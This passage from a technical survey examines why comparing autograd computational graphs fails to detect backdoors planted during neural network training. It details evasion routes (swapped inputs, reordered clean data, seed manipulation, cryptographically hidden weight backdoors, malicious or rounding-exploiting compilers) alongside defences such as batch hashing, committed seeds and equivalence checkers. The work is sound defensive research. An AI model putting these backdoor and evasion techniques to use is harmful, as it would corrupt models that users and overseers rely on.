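No later work appears to have implemented or tested the trusted computational graph, and researchers have mentioned it mainly in passing. *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code* (2023) describes it as a graph-based footprint of training in which duplicate nodes indicate tampering. The survey attributes the duplicates to the attack's multi-objective optimization, but they come from the second forward pass, so fixed coefficients would produce the same thirteen operations.

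*A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* lists the idea as future work and warns that an attacker could avoid the additional forward pass by replacing some of the training examples. In 2026, Li, Zhou and colleagues wrote that existing frameworks did not yet monitor the topology of the autograd graph, so common training software had apparently not adopted the idea five years after its publication.

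Similar proposals exist for finished models. Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, planted backdoors in language models by adding operations to the graph in the model file. They recommend hashing or signing the graphs of released models and keeping public registries of verified ones. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, also discuss inspecting and comparing exported graphs. These methods would not expose the blind attack, because it changes a model's weights but not its architecture, so the finished model has exactly the operations it should have.

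*Verde* (2025) uses a computational graph to compare the work of two trainers who claim to have run the same training program but got different results. Its graph covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer's update, whereas the graph proposed in 2021 ends at the loss. A referee uses Verde's graph to find the first operation on which the trainers disagree. This method requires someone else to carry out the same training, while a user with a trusted graph can check a run alone.

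The closest recent system is probably the one in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), built to certify how a model was trained. The trainer declares the function that carries out a training step, and the system reruns a random share of the recorded steps to check that they used that function. The paper's review of earlier methods covers zero-knowledge proofs, statistical tests and replay, but not graph comparison.

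## What a matching graph does not show

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that the loss code might evade graph comparison by updating the model without changing the graph. They knew of no efficient way to do this while preserving accuracy on the main task. However, the graph leaves out the numbers that go into its operations, and an attacker may be able to plant a backdoor by changing only those numbers.

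### Replacing inputs and labels

Suppose the loss code for the two-layer classifier receives a batch of 64 pictures, puts the trigger on 16 of them, gives those 16 the attacker's label, and runs the model once on the whole batch. Autograd records the same five operations as in honest training. The pictures and labels have no nodes in the graph, so the graph still matches the trusted one.

The attacker still gets a weighted sum of two losses, because the honest loss function averages over the batch. If a share $q$ of the inputs has the trigger, the loss is

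$$\ell = (1-q)\,\ell_m + q\,\ell_{m^*},$$

where $\ell_m$ is the average over the untouched inputs and $\ell_{m^*}$ is the average over the poisoned ones. With 16 pictures out of 64, the coefficients are 0.75 and 0.25. The negative log-likelihood computes this sum as part of its ordinary averaging, without the two multiplications and the addition that give away the full blind attack. (The formula is only approximate for models with batch normalisation, where the scores for one input also depend on the rest of the batch.)

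Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested their graph comparison only on an attack with a separate forward pass. But their constrained attack replaces half of the inputs in some batches. The way autograd builds graphs suggests that this attack would pass the comparison if the code ran the model once on the mixed batch, but fail if it ran the model on each half separately. The attack also added little computation and barely reduced ordinary accuracy, so it seems to meet both conditions they set.

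An attacker who avoids MGDA to keep the graph matching can lose some backdoor accuracy. In the "calculator" experiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that MGDA produced more accurate backdoors than any fixed share of poisoned inputs they tried. They say MGDA helps most when the hidden behaviour is complex or when one model has several backdoors. Graph comparison might therefore lead attackers to choose simpler backdoors, such as giving one fixed answer whenever the trigger is present.

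Simple backdoors can still do harm, and they can need very little poisoned data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned samples were enough to backdoor a language model. Together, those samples contained about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a tiny part of a normal training set. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German after the trigger. These experiments poisoned the stored data, but code that swapped in the same samples during training would produce the same gradients.

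Gradient shaping, an existing defence that the blind attack evaded, may work better against replaced inputs. It limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise, so that a few unusual examples have little influence. On ImageNet, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov chose settings strong enough to counter ordinary poisoning of 1% of the data. The full blind attack still reached 99% accuracy on the hidden task, because it adds a backdoor loss to every batch. They expected the constrained attack to be more vulnerable, since it changes only some batches. A user could combine gradient shaping with graph comparison, but it takes a lot of extra time and memory, and an attacker could respond by poisoning a larger share of the inputs.

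Code outside the loss function can replace values too. Image pipelines routinely crop, flip or recolour training pictures at random to help models generalise, and many use outside libraries for this augmentation. In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) hid three attacks in augmentation code, ranging from simple image transforms to a generative neural network. The malicious code alone could plant a backdoor, even though the stored dataset was clean. Augmentation normally happens before the forward pass and involves only data, so it leaves no nodes in the graph.

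The natural remedy is to hash each batch. Autograd already saves the inputs of the first matrix multiply and the labels because the backward pass needs them. A comparison program could hash these saved copies and check the hashes against those of the batch that the data loader delivered. If the loss code had changed even a single pixel or label, the hashes would differ.

The hashes would also differ if the loss code did something harmless, such as rescaling the pictures, so the program would need to repeat the rescaling before hashing. Augmentation is harder to handle, because hashing the pictures afterwards would record the poisoned versions as correct. The user has to hash the original pictures instead, and keep the augmentation code and its random seed (the number from which a program generates all its random choices) fixed, so that a checker can repeat the augmentation with a trusted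 copy of the code.

### Choosing the order of clean data

Hashes of individual examples would not stop an attacker who uses only genuine examples but chooses which ones the model trains on and when. Stochastic gradient descent assumes that each batch is a random sample of the data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, point out that developers rarely test or enforce this assumption.

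Two training steps are enough to show why order matters. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of two batches at the starting weights $\theta_1$, and let $H_2$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on batch 2. After training on batch 1 and then on batch 2, the weights are approximately

$$\theta_3 \approx \theta_1 - \eta\,(g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 H_2\, g_1.$$

Swapping the batches leaves the middle term unchanged but turns the last one into $\eta^2 H_1 g_2$. The difference is small for one pair of steps, but an attacker can arrange thousands of steps so that the differences add up.

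Changing the order of whole batches reduced an image classifier's test accuracy from about 90% to between 78% and 80%. Sorting the examples into new batches reduced it to around 30% or less. Changing only the order of batches barely affected a classifier of news articles. An owner would probably notice the damage to the image classifier, so this kind of reordering is closer to sabotage than to a hidden backdoor.

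To plant a backdoor, Shumailov and colleagues choose genuine examples that imitate poisoned ones. They work out the gradient that a poisoned batch $\hat{X}$ would produce, then look for a batch $X$ of clean, correctly labelled examples with a similar gradient, making

$$\big\| \nabla_\theta L(\hat{X}, \theta) - \nabla_\theta L(X, \theta) \big\|$$

as small as they can. Training on $X$ then moves the weights roughly as the poisoned batch would have. Picking the best of 300 random candidates worked well enough, and most models needed only three to five of these batches to learn the backdoor.

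The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. In one version, the attacker could compute the model's own gradients. In the other, the attacker had no access to the model and trained a substitute alongside it. The table shows how often the model assigned the attacker's label to a picture with the trigger.

| Attacker | Flag-like trigger, batches of 32 | Flag-like trigger, batches of 128 | White-lines trigger, batches of 32 |
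|---|---|---|---|
| Has access to the model | 91% | 69% | 34% |
| Trains a substitute | 56% | 68% | 18% |

An honest model gives the attacker's label about 10% of the time, and a model trained on pictures that really contain the trigger gives it more than 99% of the time. The paper's introduction compares 91% with access to the model and 68% without, but these figures come from different batch sizes. When the batch size is the same, the gap is either 35 points or about one point, depending on which batch size is used. The results also varied a lot with the label the attacker chose. Both triggers affect 30% of the picture, which makes them far more conspicuous than the single pixel in the blind attack. Even so, the white-lines trigger worked poorly. Ordinary accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of an honestly trained model's.

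Every batch in this attack goes through the normal loss function once, so the graph matches. The attacker's code would be in the data loader, the storage system or the operating system, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assume the attacker can't tamper with.

Although the paper describes the attack as reordering, the backdoor version can repeat some examples and leave others out. A program that counted how often each example appeared in a pass through the data could therefore catch it. A stricter remedy is for the user to publish a commitment to a seed before training, and for a standard generator to turn that seed into the order of the whole dataset. For the tutorial's 60,000 pictures of clothing, anyone with the seed could work out which 64 pictures belong in step 500 and compare their hashes with those of the batch used. Shumailov and colleagues similarly recommend that developers be able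 to show where the randomness behind their batches came from.

This is harder for an outsider who checks the run after training. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) explains that such a verifier would need to confirm that each batch was sampled at random and that the gradient was computed from it. Checking the gradient means recomputing it, so the verifier has to repeat every training step. A user who checks the run during training can compare the hashes and the graph at each step, while the batch and the loss are still in memory.

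### Backdoors in the random starting weights

Training uses random numbers to set the model's starting weights as well as the order of the data. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that control over such random numbers can be enough to plant a backdoor. In their construction, the malicious trainer runs exactly the algorithm the client asked for, on the client's own unaltered data.

The construction uses a network with one hidden layer. The program draws the weights $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$ of that layer at random and never trains them. It trains only the output weights $w_i$, and the model's answer is

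$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big( \sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big) \Big),$$

where $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ multiplies the entries of $g_i$ and $x$ pairwise and adds up the results. The attacker replaces the ordinary random numbers with ones that have a hidden pattern. Adding a secret vector to any input shifts every $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ by roughly a whole number plus one half. Since $\cos(2\pi(t + \tfrac{1}{2})) = -\cos(2\pi t)$, every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

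Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can distinguish this model from an honest one, even with access to all the weights, the training data and the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, as does much post-quantum cryptography. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, assuming that a faint pattern affecting a few coordinates is hard to find in high-dimensional random data.

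Both constructions depend on a random layer that training never changes. Most neural networks start from random weights and then train all of them, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether these backdoors could survive that. The cosine backdoor also has the practical weakness that anyone who obtains an input both with and without the secret vector can subtract one from the other to recover the vector and use the backdoor too.

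Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, identify a more basic weakness. Someone without the secret vector can efficiently find changes to an input that are even more effective than those the cosine backdoor provides, so the attacker gains no real advantage. Their own theorem, from July 2026, covers deep networks and gives the attacker a provable advantage, on three conditions:

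- The first layer is a random matrix that compresses $n$ input values into a smaller number $m$, and training leaves it fixed.
- The remaining layers neither shrink nor stretch distances by too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are.

The attacker first picks a secret vector $z$ whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$. The attacker then draws the rows of the first-layer matrix $A$ from the usual normal distribution, but only from among rows that give almost zero when multiplied by $z$. It follows that

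$$A(x + z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax,$$

and the later layers receive nearly the same numbers for $x + z$ as for $x$. The attacker can't choose the model's answer with this backdoor. Instead, he or she can change an input without the output changing as it should, for instance to get an altered picture past a system that looks for differences.

Training uses the same data and weight updates as the honest algorithm and differs only in the random numbers for the first layer. Ignoring logarithmic factors, any test beats guessing by at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, however much computing power the tester has. This part of the theorem needs no cryptographic assumption. The theorem uses the lattice assumption only to show that nobody without $z$ can find pairs of inputs that collide as closely.

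Bogdanov and colleagues tested matrices with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows. Multiplying by the secret vector gave a result of length around $10^{-10}$, while the best of three search algorithms reached lengths of 0.03 to 0.13. They note that a backdoor this strong is outside the theorem's guarantee of undetectability, though finding it might still be impractical. They also built a model for pictures of clothing with $m = 256$ and $n = 784$, which makes $\sqrt{m/n}$ about 0.57, far too large for the theorem to guarantee that the backdoor is undetectable. The experiment shows that the collisions work in a trained network, but the theorem's guarantee becomes strong only when the first layer compresses its input much more.

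Graph comparison would not detect a backdoor in a layer that multiplies ordinary data by a fixed matrix. Neither the matrix nor the data requires gradients, so autograd would not record the multiplication, and the layer would be missing from both the honest graph and the poisoned graph.

### Trying many seeds

A dishonest trainer can also exploit randomness without cryptography by training repeatedly with different seeds and keeping the most useful result. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) tested this with logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two classes. They trained 1,000 models on each of five datasets, changing only the seed.

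A prediction counted as confident if the reference model's probability was outside the range from 0.45 to 0.55. Changing the seed could reverse up to 13.5% of the confident predictions on a chess dataset and up to 1.5% on a heart-disease dataset. These percentages are the chance that an attacker who cared about one particular case, such as one loan application, could find a suitable seed, not the error rate of a single model. Each of the 1,000 training runs was carried out honestly, so any check of the chosen run would pass.

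Committing to a seed is therefore not enough if the trainer can try out seeds first. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to secure the randomness: the client supplies it, the trainer proves that it was sampled correctly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate it together. Tan and colleagues point out that if clients supply the seed, the trainer would have to retrain the model for each user who wants to verify it. A public source of random numbers avoids this, but everyone then has to trust that source.

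Two parties can generate a seed jointly. Each picks a random number and publishes a commitment to it. Once both commitments are public, they reveal the numbers and combine them into the seed. Neither can steer the result, because each had to choose before learning the other's number. If one refuses to reveal, the other must treat this as a failed check. Otherwise a dishonest trainer could keep restarting until it got a seed that suited it.

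The trainer also has to commit to the data, the code and the settings before the seed exists. Otherwise, the trainer could alter one unimportant example and in effect get a new random draw. Someone who trains a model in-house has a simpler task, because the threat is the library and not the person running it. They can pick the seed, recompute the starting weights with a separate, trusted program, and compare hashes.

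### Changing the weights directly

PyTorch does not enforce the assumption that loss code can affect the weights only through the loss it returns. Any code with a reference to the model can overwrite its weights inside a no-grad block, where autograd records nothing.

Loss code could also run its own backward pass on a hidden loss. The next update would then include the hidden gradients, unless the training loop cleared the stored gradients first. In both cases, the returned loss could have an ordinary value and a matching graph. It is clear without an experiment that PyTorch allows this, although an attacker would still have to keep the model accurate.

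A user can guard against both tricks just before the backward pass, by checking that the weights have not changed since the last update and that the gradient stores are empty. (Some programs deliberately add up gradients over several batches. They would have to compare the stores with their earlier contents instead.)

An attacker can also tamper with a model after training. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, planted backdoors by editing the weights of trained image classifiers. Their method finds neurons that the model hardly uses, makes them respond strongly to the trigger, and connects them to the attacker's chosen answer. It needs only a small number of examples similar to the training data, not the training data itself. Across four datasets and four network designs, at least 96% of inputs with the trigger produced the attacker's chosen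 answer, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by at most about three percentage points.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also edits a model after training, but its method borrows from the cryptographic constructions. The attacker slightly stretches one layer's weights in a secret direction, then searches for a change to the input that activates the backdoor. This works on normally trained deep image classifiers, which the proofs about fixed random layers do not cover.

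Because these edits happen after the last training step, even a complete set of matching graphs cannot reveal them. The remedy is to hash the weights immediately after the last update and sign the hash together with the training record. Anyone who receives the model can then hash it again and compare the results. Some legitimate changes, such as storing the weights at lower precision to save memory, also alter the hash, so each needs its own record. Hong and colleagues go further and recommend that an outsourced model come with a cryptographic proof of the whole training computation.

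Training a suspicious model a little longer may not remove a backdoor. Hong and colleagues designed their edits to resist further training, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such training can fail completely. They showed how to convert any network into one that computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every possible loss, so gradient descent never changes it. The converted network has one more layer than the original, so in this case comparing its graph with the original model's could reveal the change.

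### Proving that a model is close to the optimum

Instead of securing every input to training, Tan and colleagues propose a check on the result. For some kinds of model, the data and the loss function determine a single best set of weights, $w^*$. The trainer proves that the finished model $w$ is within a small distance $\epsilon$ of it:

$$\| w - w^* \| \le \epsilon.$$

They call this property optimum vicinity. Nobody needs to know $w^*$ to check it. If the loss is convex, it has the shape of a bowl, with no separate dips where training could get stuck. Adding a common penalty on large weights, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, ensures that the bowl curves upwards by at least $\lambda$ in every direction. The gradient is zero at the bottom and must grow at least in proportion to the distance from it, which gives

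$$\| w - w^* \| \le \frac{\| \nabla L(w) \|}{\lambda}.$$

For example, if $\lambda = 0.1$ and the gradient at the finished model has length 0.0005, the model is at most 0.005 from the optimum. The trainer computes one gradient over the whole dataset and proves in zero knowledge that it is short enough, without revealing the data or the model.

A small distance also limits how much any prediction can differ from the best model's. In logistic regression, the predicted probability for an input $x$ can differ by at most $0.25\,\|x\|\,\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and an input of length 10, the limit is 0.025, which is too small to change the answer for a prediction of 0.6. Tan and colleagues sampled 1,000 models within this distance of the optimum for each dataset, and none reversed a confident prediction.

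The proofs took between 13 minutes and just under five hours, depending on the dataset, and each established a distance below 0.01. The number of training steps does not affect the size of the computation to be proved. By one measure, proving all 1,000 passes through the data would have required a computation about 246 times as large.

This single check covers most of what graph comparison misses. The order of the data, the seed, leftover gradients and later edits can't move the model further than $\epsilon$ from the optimum without making the proof fail. The check would also expose a modified loss function if the verifier computes the gradient with the unmodified loss. A model trained on the sum of an ordinary loss and a backdoor loss converges to a point where the gradient of the sum is zero, and in general the gradient of the ordinary loss is not zero there. The check would not catch poisoned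 examples in the dataset, because the optimum for poisoned data already includes the backdoor.

The restriction to convex problems is severe. Tan and colleagues tested logistic regression and support vector machines, both simple classification methods. They mention research that reformulates the training of some neural networks as convex problems, but accept that their technique does not apply to the deep networks that other proofs of training target. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, which aims for verification that takes less compute than training, is also limited to convex problems.

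Deep networks have many sets of weights with similarly low loss, and some of them may contain backdoors, so a small gradient is weak evidence that a network has none. The converted networks of Goldwasser and colleagues have a gradient of exactly zero whether or not they contain a backdoor. A user who wants to rely on graph comparison for a deep network therefore has to secure each of the other parts of training separately.

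| What the attacker changes | Does the graph change? | What else the check must fix |
|---|---|---|
| The loss, using a separate forward pass | Yes | Nothing more for this attack |
| Inputs or labels, before the only forward pass | No | Hashes of the batches that reach the model |
| Augmentation code | No | The original data, the augmentation code and its seed |
| The order or choice of clean examples | No | An order committed to before training |
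| The random starting weights | No | A jointly generated seed and a hash of the starting weights |
| The seed, by trying many | No | A jointly generated seed, drawn after the data, code and settings are fixed |
| Weights or gradient stores, during training | No | A hash of the weights after each update, and empty gradient stores before each backward pass |
| Weights, after training | No | A signed hash of the final weights |

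## Capturing a real training step as a graph

The comparison proposed in 2021 requires an exact match, and harmless changes to the software can break it. The five-operation classifier ends with log-softmax and negative log-likelihood. Suppose a new version of the library fuses the two into a single operation to save time. The graph now has four operations:

```
CrossEntropy
  MatrixMultiply
    ReLU
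      MatrixMultiply
        [gradient store for W1]
    [gradient store for W2]
```

The loss and the gradients are the same as before, apart from rounding, but the graph has a different hash, and a node-by-node comparison fails at the first node. The user can't tell from these mismatches whether the library has become faster or someone has tampered with the loss.

### Why honest steps produce different graphs

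Some mismatches appear after an upgrade or a change of settings, and others appear from one batch to the next.

**Branches.** Because autograd records only the branches that run, a condition that depends on the data can give two honest batches different graphs.

**Sequence length.** Language models train on texts of different lengths. The operations are often the same for each length, but a hash that includes array sizes would change whenever the length did. Leaving out the sizes doesn't always help. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system Amazon uses to validate language model training, points out that newer kinds of layer can run different code for short and long texts.

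**Mixture-of-experts models** contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The number of tokens each expert gets is unknown until the router has run. In a simple implementation, an expert that gets no tokens adds no nodes to the graph. If each token goes to one of eight experts, a single layer can produce up to 255 different graphs.

**Mixed precision.** To save time, programs often keep the weights as 32-bit numbers but do most of the arithmetic in 16 bits. Each conversion of a tensor that requires a gradient adds a node to the graph. In the small classifier, PyTorch would convert both weight matrices to 16 bits and the scores back to 32 bits, which raises the number of operations from five to eight.

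Activation checkpointing saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass. One of PyTorch's two versions runs a block of layers without recording its operations, then adds a single node for the whole block. Programmers can also write custom operations with their own backward pass, and autograd records each as one node too. An attacker could hide a second forward pass behind such a node, so a reference has to specify the code of every custom operation as well as its name.

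Wen and colleagues validated training on up to 16 machines with eight GPUs each. At that scale, software splits the model and the data across GPUs and inserts collectives, operations that exchange or add up results between GPUs, so the same model can have a different graph on 64 GPUs than on 128.

A team can avoid many false alarms by freezing its settings and library versions for the whole run and building the reference with the same ones. Freezing versions is good practice anyway because, as Wen and colleagues note, a library older than the framework expects can change the results without raising an error. Freezing doesn't help with branches or routing, which vary with the data.

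### Recognising equivalent graphs

Ideally, the comparison program would accept any code that computes the same loss as the reference, but no program can decide this for arbitrary code. Suppose one loss function returns the ordinary loss, and a second runs some program $P$, ignores the result, and then returns the ordinary loss. The two are equivalent only if $P$ eventually stops, so a perfect equivalence checker could also decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

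A graph without loops always stops, so the proof doesn't apply to it. A checker could in principle compare two such graphs by trying every input, but a single 28 by 28 greyscale image with 256 shades has about $10^{1888}$ possible values. Practical checkers therefore accept a graph only if they can prove that it matches the reference, and they reject some graphs that do match because they can't find a proof.

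The simplest such method is to rewrite both graphs in a canonical form, a standard way of writing a computation, before hashing them. The documentation for *torch.export*, PyTorch's tool for saving graphs, describes a suitable set of operators. A graph exported for training can use about 3,000 operators, but PyTorch can rewrite it for inference (running a finished model) with a core set of about 180. If the rewriting rules split the fused cross-entropy back into log-softmax and negative log-likelihood, the four-operation graph and the five-operation graph get the same hash.

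The checker has to use its own fixed copy of the rules, because users can supply new ones. One example in the documentation replaces a convolution with twice the convolution, and an attacker could use a rule like that to make a poisoned graph look untampered.

A project can also publish a list of permitted graphs. Two precision settings, checkpointing on or off, and three GPU counts give 12 graphs, which an expert could review. The list becomes too long to review if a model has several layers with 255 variants each.

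More powerful checkers search for a proof that two different-looking graphs are equivalent. Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*, compare a model's graph for one device with its graph for many. Their tool uses rules such as

$$\begin{pmatrix} A_1 & A_2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} B_1 \\ B_2 \end{pmatrix} = A_1 B_1 + A_2 B_2,$$

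which justifies giving each product on the right to a different GPU and adding the results. It stores everything it has proved equal in an e-graph, a data structure that groups equivalent expressions. If the final outputs end up in the same group, the graphs are equivalent.

The tool works through a model layer by layer and reuses its proofs for identical layers. It verified models as large as the 405-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 within minutes on an ordinary machine. It also caught 17 of 19 known bugs and found five new ones in Amazon's software. Zulkifli and colleagues say that an earlier method based on logical formulas can take days on very large models. They accept that their tool will fail to verify some correct graphs, which is the safer kind of error for a security check.

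*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for comparing versions of a model that different teams have written in different ways. The tool runs both versions, looks for intermediate results that agree, and derives new rules to explain the agreement. It found 10 of 13 known bugs and eight new problems that developers confirmed. So far it handles only inference graphs, which contain no loss or backward pass.

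This method's main security weakness is how it treats opaque kernels. A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, and hand-written kernels often combine many operations into one unit that a checker can't see inside. Zhan and colleagues test these kernels on random inputs. That can expose an accidental bug, but a malicious kernel that misbehaves only on a rare trigger would almost certainly pass. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) describes a distributed training system in which programmers declare such regions either transparent, so that the system checks their outputs, or opaque, so that it accepts them unchecked.

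### Comparing gradients instead of graphs

Wen and colleagues avoid the problem of equivalent graphs by comparing the results of a training step. Their system requires an exact match wherever correct training has only one possible result, such as the library versions, the tokens and labels, and the weights it loads. Gradients vary slightly with rounding, so for these the system computes

$$s = \frac{\| g - g_{ref} \|}{\| g_{ref} \|},$$

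where $g$ is the gradient from the real training software and $g_{ref}$ comes from separate code that runs in 32-bit precision on an ordinary processor. It also measures two kinds of noise: the difference between two identical runs, and the difference between running the reference in 16 and in 32 bits. The check fails if $s$ is more than four times the larger of the two. If they were 0.5% and 1%, for example, the gradients could differ by up to 4%.

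In September and October 2026, the system found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models. In 32 of these, training continued without an error. The problems were ordinary faults, and Wen and colleagues did not test a deliberate attack. A backdoor loss that is active from the first step would probably change the gradients by far more than a few percent. But the gradient check covers single steps before the long run begins, so an attack that activates only after the training loss has fallen could pass it.

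### From recorded graphs to captured programs

Autograd's graph records a step that has already run. Frameworks can now also capture a graph in advance, save it as a program, and run that program in place of the original code. Their developers wanted faster training and easier deployment, but the feature also suits a security check, because an expert can review the captured program once and the user can then run exactly that program. Liu and Sharma build on this idea by sealing exported training steps.

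A graph captured with PyTorch's export tool also contains more than autograd's graph, because the tool records all tensor operations, including those that need no gradient. If a loss function pastes a trigger onto the images before its only forward pass, autograd records nothing unusual, but the exported graph includes the pasting operation. This removes one of the main blind spots of the 2021 proposal, as long as the capture includes the whole loss function.

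Capturing the step as a graph also helps against delayed attacks. Suppose the malicious code adds a backdoor loss only when the ordinary loss is below 2. The export tool can't record an ordinary Python branch that depends on a tensor's value, so it stops with an error. The attacker could use PyTorch's conditional operator instead, but then both branches appear in the graph, where the expert can see them. If the code counts steps in a Python variable, the export normally records only the branch for the current count, so a graph exported at step 0 never runs the attack, however many times it is executed.

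This protection depends on the kind of capture. PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, runs anything it can't capture as ordinary Python. It also makes a new graph when certain conditions in the Python code change. A user would therefore have to check each new graph and the code that runs between graphs.

The tools also differ in how much of the training step they include:

| Tool | Backward pass | Optimizer |
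|---|---|---|
| `torch.export` | No, autograd derives it when the program runs | No |
| `torch.compile` | Yes, for the parts it captures | Only if the user compiles it too |
| PyTorch's joint graph export | Yes | No |
| PyTorch's graph trainer | Yes | Yes, along with the collectives |
| `jax.export` | If the exported function computes it, or on request | If the exported function includes it |

An answer in the PyTorch forum thread *The forward graphs captured by torch.export and aot_export_module are different* explains the first row by noting that users can save the forward graph, load it later and train on it with ordinary autograd. The joint export saves both the forward and backward passes, but PyTorch's *Joint with descriptors* still calls it experimental.

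JAX, a library from Google, makes it easier to capture the whole training step. JAX programmers usually write the step as a function that takes the old weights and a batch and returns the new weights, so exporting that function includes the backward pass and the optimizer. The exported graph is in StableHLO, a set of operations that several compilers can read.

JAX's *Exporting and serializing staged-out computations* lists restrictions that matter for a signed reference. JAX only guarantees that an exported program will run on versions up to six months newer or three weeks older than the one that exported it. A team that trains for longer, or wants to repeat a run a year later, has to keep the old software or get a new export reviewed. A program exported for eight GPUs generally can't run on four. If the user asks JAX to save the gradient function separately, that function includes any gradient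 rules the programmer wrote by hand. These rules may not match the forward pass, so the expert has to review both.

### Where capture fails

By default, PyTorch's export tool fixes the size of every input, so a program exported with 32 examples fails on 64. The user can mark a size as variable, and the graph then contains a symbol instead of a fixed number. This works well for batch size and text length, because both are known before the step begins.

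Capturing a training step is harder for a mixture of experts, because tensor sizes depend on the router's decisions during the step. PyTorch's *Making PT2 Symbolic Tracing Reliable for Distributed Workloads* (2026) describes an attempt to capture the training of a DeepSeek-V3 model. Every layer of the software either crashed or silently replaced the variable sizes with the fixed sizes from one batch. The developers needed 11 fixes in parts of PyTorch from its basic operations to its compiler. Their graph trainer can now capture a full training step, including the optimizer and the collectives, as one graph.

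Capturing a step at a lower level, as a CUDA graph, is also difficult. A CUDA graph is a recording of the commands that a program sends to an NVIDIA GPU. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B*, a guide to training that model, calls recording a full iteration this way "extremely challenging in practice", partly because the software is so complex.

Research models with fixed sizes and simple losses are fairly easy to capture as a graph, but the largest training runs need specialised software. A signed graph for such a run would also depend on that software being correct.

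### The Python code around the graph

An exported program takes the weights, pictures and labels as inputs. Ordinary Python code controls which arrays are passed in and what happens to the results. One example in PyTorch's documentation captures a function that doubles its input in place. The captured graph only returns the doubled values, and a wrapper outside the graph copies them over the original.

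An attacker who changed such a wrapper could copy different values into the model, and the graph would still match. The hashes of batches and weights described earlier would expose this, because they check the data on both sides of the captured program.

The JAX documentation warns users to load exported programs only from trusted sources, because running one can call any custom function registered in the library. The user should therefore check the file's signature before loading the program.

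### Compilers and GPU kernels

A node in a graph represents an operation, such as a matrix multiply, and a compiler selects the kernels that carry it out. Compiled PyTorch code does not give exactly the same numbers as uncompiled code. The PyTorch developer ezyang (2025) lists three causes: the compiler skips some conversions between 16 and 32 bits, may use a different matrix multiplication routine, and may add numbers in a different order.

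A malicious compiler can go much further and add a backdoor to a finished model while compiling it. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) modified TVM, a widely used compiler for neural networks, to do this. The added code checks the input for a secret pattern and, if it finds one, outputs the attacker's answer. The backdoor is not present in the training data, the weights or the original graph.

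In pictures, the pattern covers 10 by 10 pixels in three colours. Each value either equals a base colour or differs from it by one step, too little for a person to notice. This gives 300 yes-or-no choices, so a tester has practically no chance of finding the pattern by guessing. In text, the pattern can be the spacing between seven uses of the word "and". The researchers found no matches for their example in Wikipedia. The backdoor worked every time and had no effect on ordinary inputs.

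Clifford and colleagues considered several ways to catch it:

- A signature on the compiled model shows who released it, but the signer may have used an infected compiler.
- Some testers rewrite a model without changing its meaning and check that the compiled versions agree. Here they would agree, because both versions contain the backdoor and neither test includes the trigger.
- Inspecting the compiled program can work for someone who knows what to look for. In one language model, the backdoor added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000 lines.
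- Running the model a second time with a little random noise in the input may break the trigger, but it doubles the cost, and an attacker could design a sturdier trigger.

They conclude that users need evidence of where every part of the pipeline came from, including the compiler.

They experiment on finished models but note that attackers could also target the compilation of training code. A malicious compiler could add a backdoor loss when it compiles a signed graph, and comparing graphs made before compilation would not detect it. But the user could run the same step without the compiler and compare the gradients, as Wen and colleagues do with their separate reference code. This would work only if the attack was active on the step the user tested.

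Even a compiler that nobody has tampered with can activate a backdoor. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits the tiny rounding differences ordinary compilers introduce. The attacker publishes a model in which the trigger has no effect until someone compiles the model. To build it, the attacker finds a trigger that gives some neuron a slightly different value in the compiled model, then sets the neuron's threshold so that the trigger switches it on only after compilation. The later layers turn this small difference into the attacker's chosen answer.

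Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with three compilers, on CPUs and GPUs. Before compilation, the trigger worked no better than chance, and four backdoor detectors found nothing suspicious. After compilation, it worked on at least 96.6% of inputs, and on all of them in most settings. Further training reduced the success rate to between 5% and 24%, still above chance.

Comparing graphs doesn't help here because the compiled program is mathematically equivalent to the original. Existing compiler verification methods check for logical errors, and Chen and colleagues say these methods can't be applied directly to rounding.

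The paper also reports "natural triggers" in 31 of 100 popular models that nobody had tampered with. The researchers searched for inputs that gave two answers nearly equal scores, so that a rounding difference could change the model's output. This result is much less alarming than the attack, because the patterns they found were large and an attacker would have little control over the answer.

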